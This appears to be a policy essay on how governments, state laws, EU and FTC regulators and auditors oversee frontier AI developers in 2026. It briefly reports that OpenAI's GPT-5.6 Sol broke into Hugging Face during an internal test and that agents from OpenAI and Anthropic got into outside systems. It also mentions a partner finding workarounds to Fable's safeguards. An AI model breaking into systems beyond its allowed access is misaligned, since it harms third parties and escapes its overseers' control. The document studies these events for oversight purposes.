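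On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards for public use. This in effect imposed a licence on Anthropic, ten days after the administration had signed an order that ruled out licences. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both for customers in response. The company said that the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones.

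The government let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Commerce Secretary, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI delayed the wider release but said such a process should not become the normal way to release a model.

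Outsiders changed a model's release more decisively in this case than in any other involving AI developers, but it is less clear whether they made anyone safer. The government did not publish its tests or its reasons. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, officials had singled out one company for a common problem. The limit on GPT-5.6 also covered only its release to outside partners. In July, during a test inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face.

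### State laws and their first year

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required yearly independent audits. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower and less strict bill, which came into force on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents.

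*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains SB 53 as a response to how fast AI changes. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, while the state collects evidence and checks their claims.

California's SB 53 did not cover the first reported break-in by a runaway AI model, the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only when it causes death or injury, and the attack hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the outcome a mistake.

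The law also requires companies to follow their safety frameworks, but it lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and give reasons. Eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave its reasons.

The protection for whistleblowers is narrow too. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect a researcher who takes the same concern to METR. An employee who sues can obtain a court order and lawyers' fees but not damages, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier* (2025).

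The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. No penalty is publicly known. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will not apply until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the March 2026 version came to resemble California's SB 53. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*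 (2025) lists it as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations. It is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

When California did go to court, it relied on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. In California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he argued that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. He sued on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)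 reports his claim that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state calls this a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", much as the Columbia board had blamed NASA's culture.

OpenAI had promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments before the state sued, so the suit did not cause those changes. Bonta's office also said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, although the company had told CBS News it looked forward to providing information. If Bonta is right, even an official with a subpoena can still depend on the company for the facts.

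The states may also lose some of these powers. In 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Bonta opposes the order.

### Brussels and the Federal Trade Commission

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that fine could be far larger than the penalties under American state laws.

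The Commission had not used these powers against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December. In the autumn, it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after each disclosed that its agents had got into outside systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could regulate the products but not the tests in which the break-ins happened.

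The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI law to enforce, so it uses its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices, under which a broken public promise can count as deception. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change the design of its models. No resulting change to testing or release is known at either company.

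So far, the clearest effect of the laws has been on the documents developers publish. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements. A regulator can now hold a company to what it has published, so a developer may test more carefully or promise less.

### Audits and the objections to them

Illinois went further than California and New York. The act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 is the first in the country to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in January 2028 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, 2026).

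Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for such audits. They argue that publishing more information cannot settle whether a company is safe, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. Banks and manufacturers face the same problem, and they let outsiders inspect confidential records and publish their conclusions. An AI auditor would interview staff and read internal records to examine the whole organisation, including its unreleased models, security and decision-making.

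Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The group recommends the first level for all leading developers and the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, for the most advanced. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some members of the group work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they know the difficulties but also stand to gain from the work.

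One objection to outside oversight is that outsiders know too little. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee the most advanced models by itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest complementing outside oversight with internal audit, which most large listed companies use. Internal auditors work for the company, have wide access to its records and report directly to the board, so they can see more than an outsider, and more often, with less risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors' independence is harder to secure, especially in companies still led by their founders; NASA's safety staff, for their part, had inside access but lacked independence.

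Outsiders sometimes know more than insiders. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that insiders miss problems partly because internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. A conversation that a security researcher would recognise as manipulation, for example, may seem harmless to a child. They collected cases of harm to users from childhood to old age, so their evidence is stronger for consumer products than for the catastrophic risks that the state laws address.

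They also point to aviation, medicines and finance, where the law does not accept a company's word that it is safe or solvent. These precedents are less reassuring than they seem, because the American aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, a case that Barkett and colleagues use as an example of drift.

The second objection is that an auditor relies on the company for data and often for income. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic has shown how much an audit depends on the access a company allows. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. *Trust but Verify*, the report on SB 53, illustrates the need for such rules. By the time it appeared, one of its writers was at Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives the incident reports,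 and one of its advisers was at OpenAI.

The third objection is that audits reward paperwork. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own published standards. The company with the vaguest framework may therefore find it easiest to pass. TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, was concerned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Hospital residents falsified their time sheets even though their 80-hour limit was easy to measure.

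Gomez and colleagues show why the problem may be hard to avoid. Governance audits, which cover committees and decision rights, are cheap, stay valid for a long time and hardly interfere with development. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger and can hold up a release, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Companies therefore have reason to prefer the kind of audit that reveals least about the model. Frequent releases make this worse. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company could release three between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues propose reviews after every major release or serious incident, and conclusions that expire when the facts behind them change.

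They also want a public body to set standards for auditors and withdraw approval from bad ones, as the United States has done for accountants. Without such a body, companies could look for a lenient auditor. The Decoder reported that OpenAI supports compulsory audits and compulsory testing by CAISI, and noted that such rules would also favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper competitors. Under any of these schemes, an auditor could tell a board or a regulator that a model was unsafe but could not stop its release.
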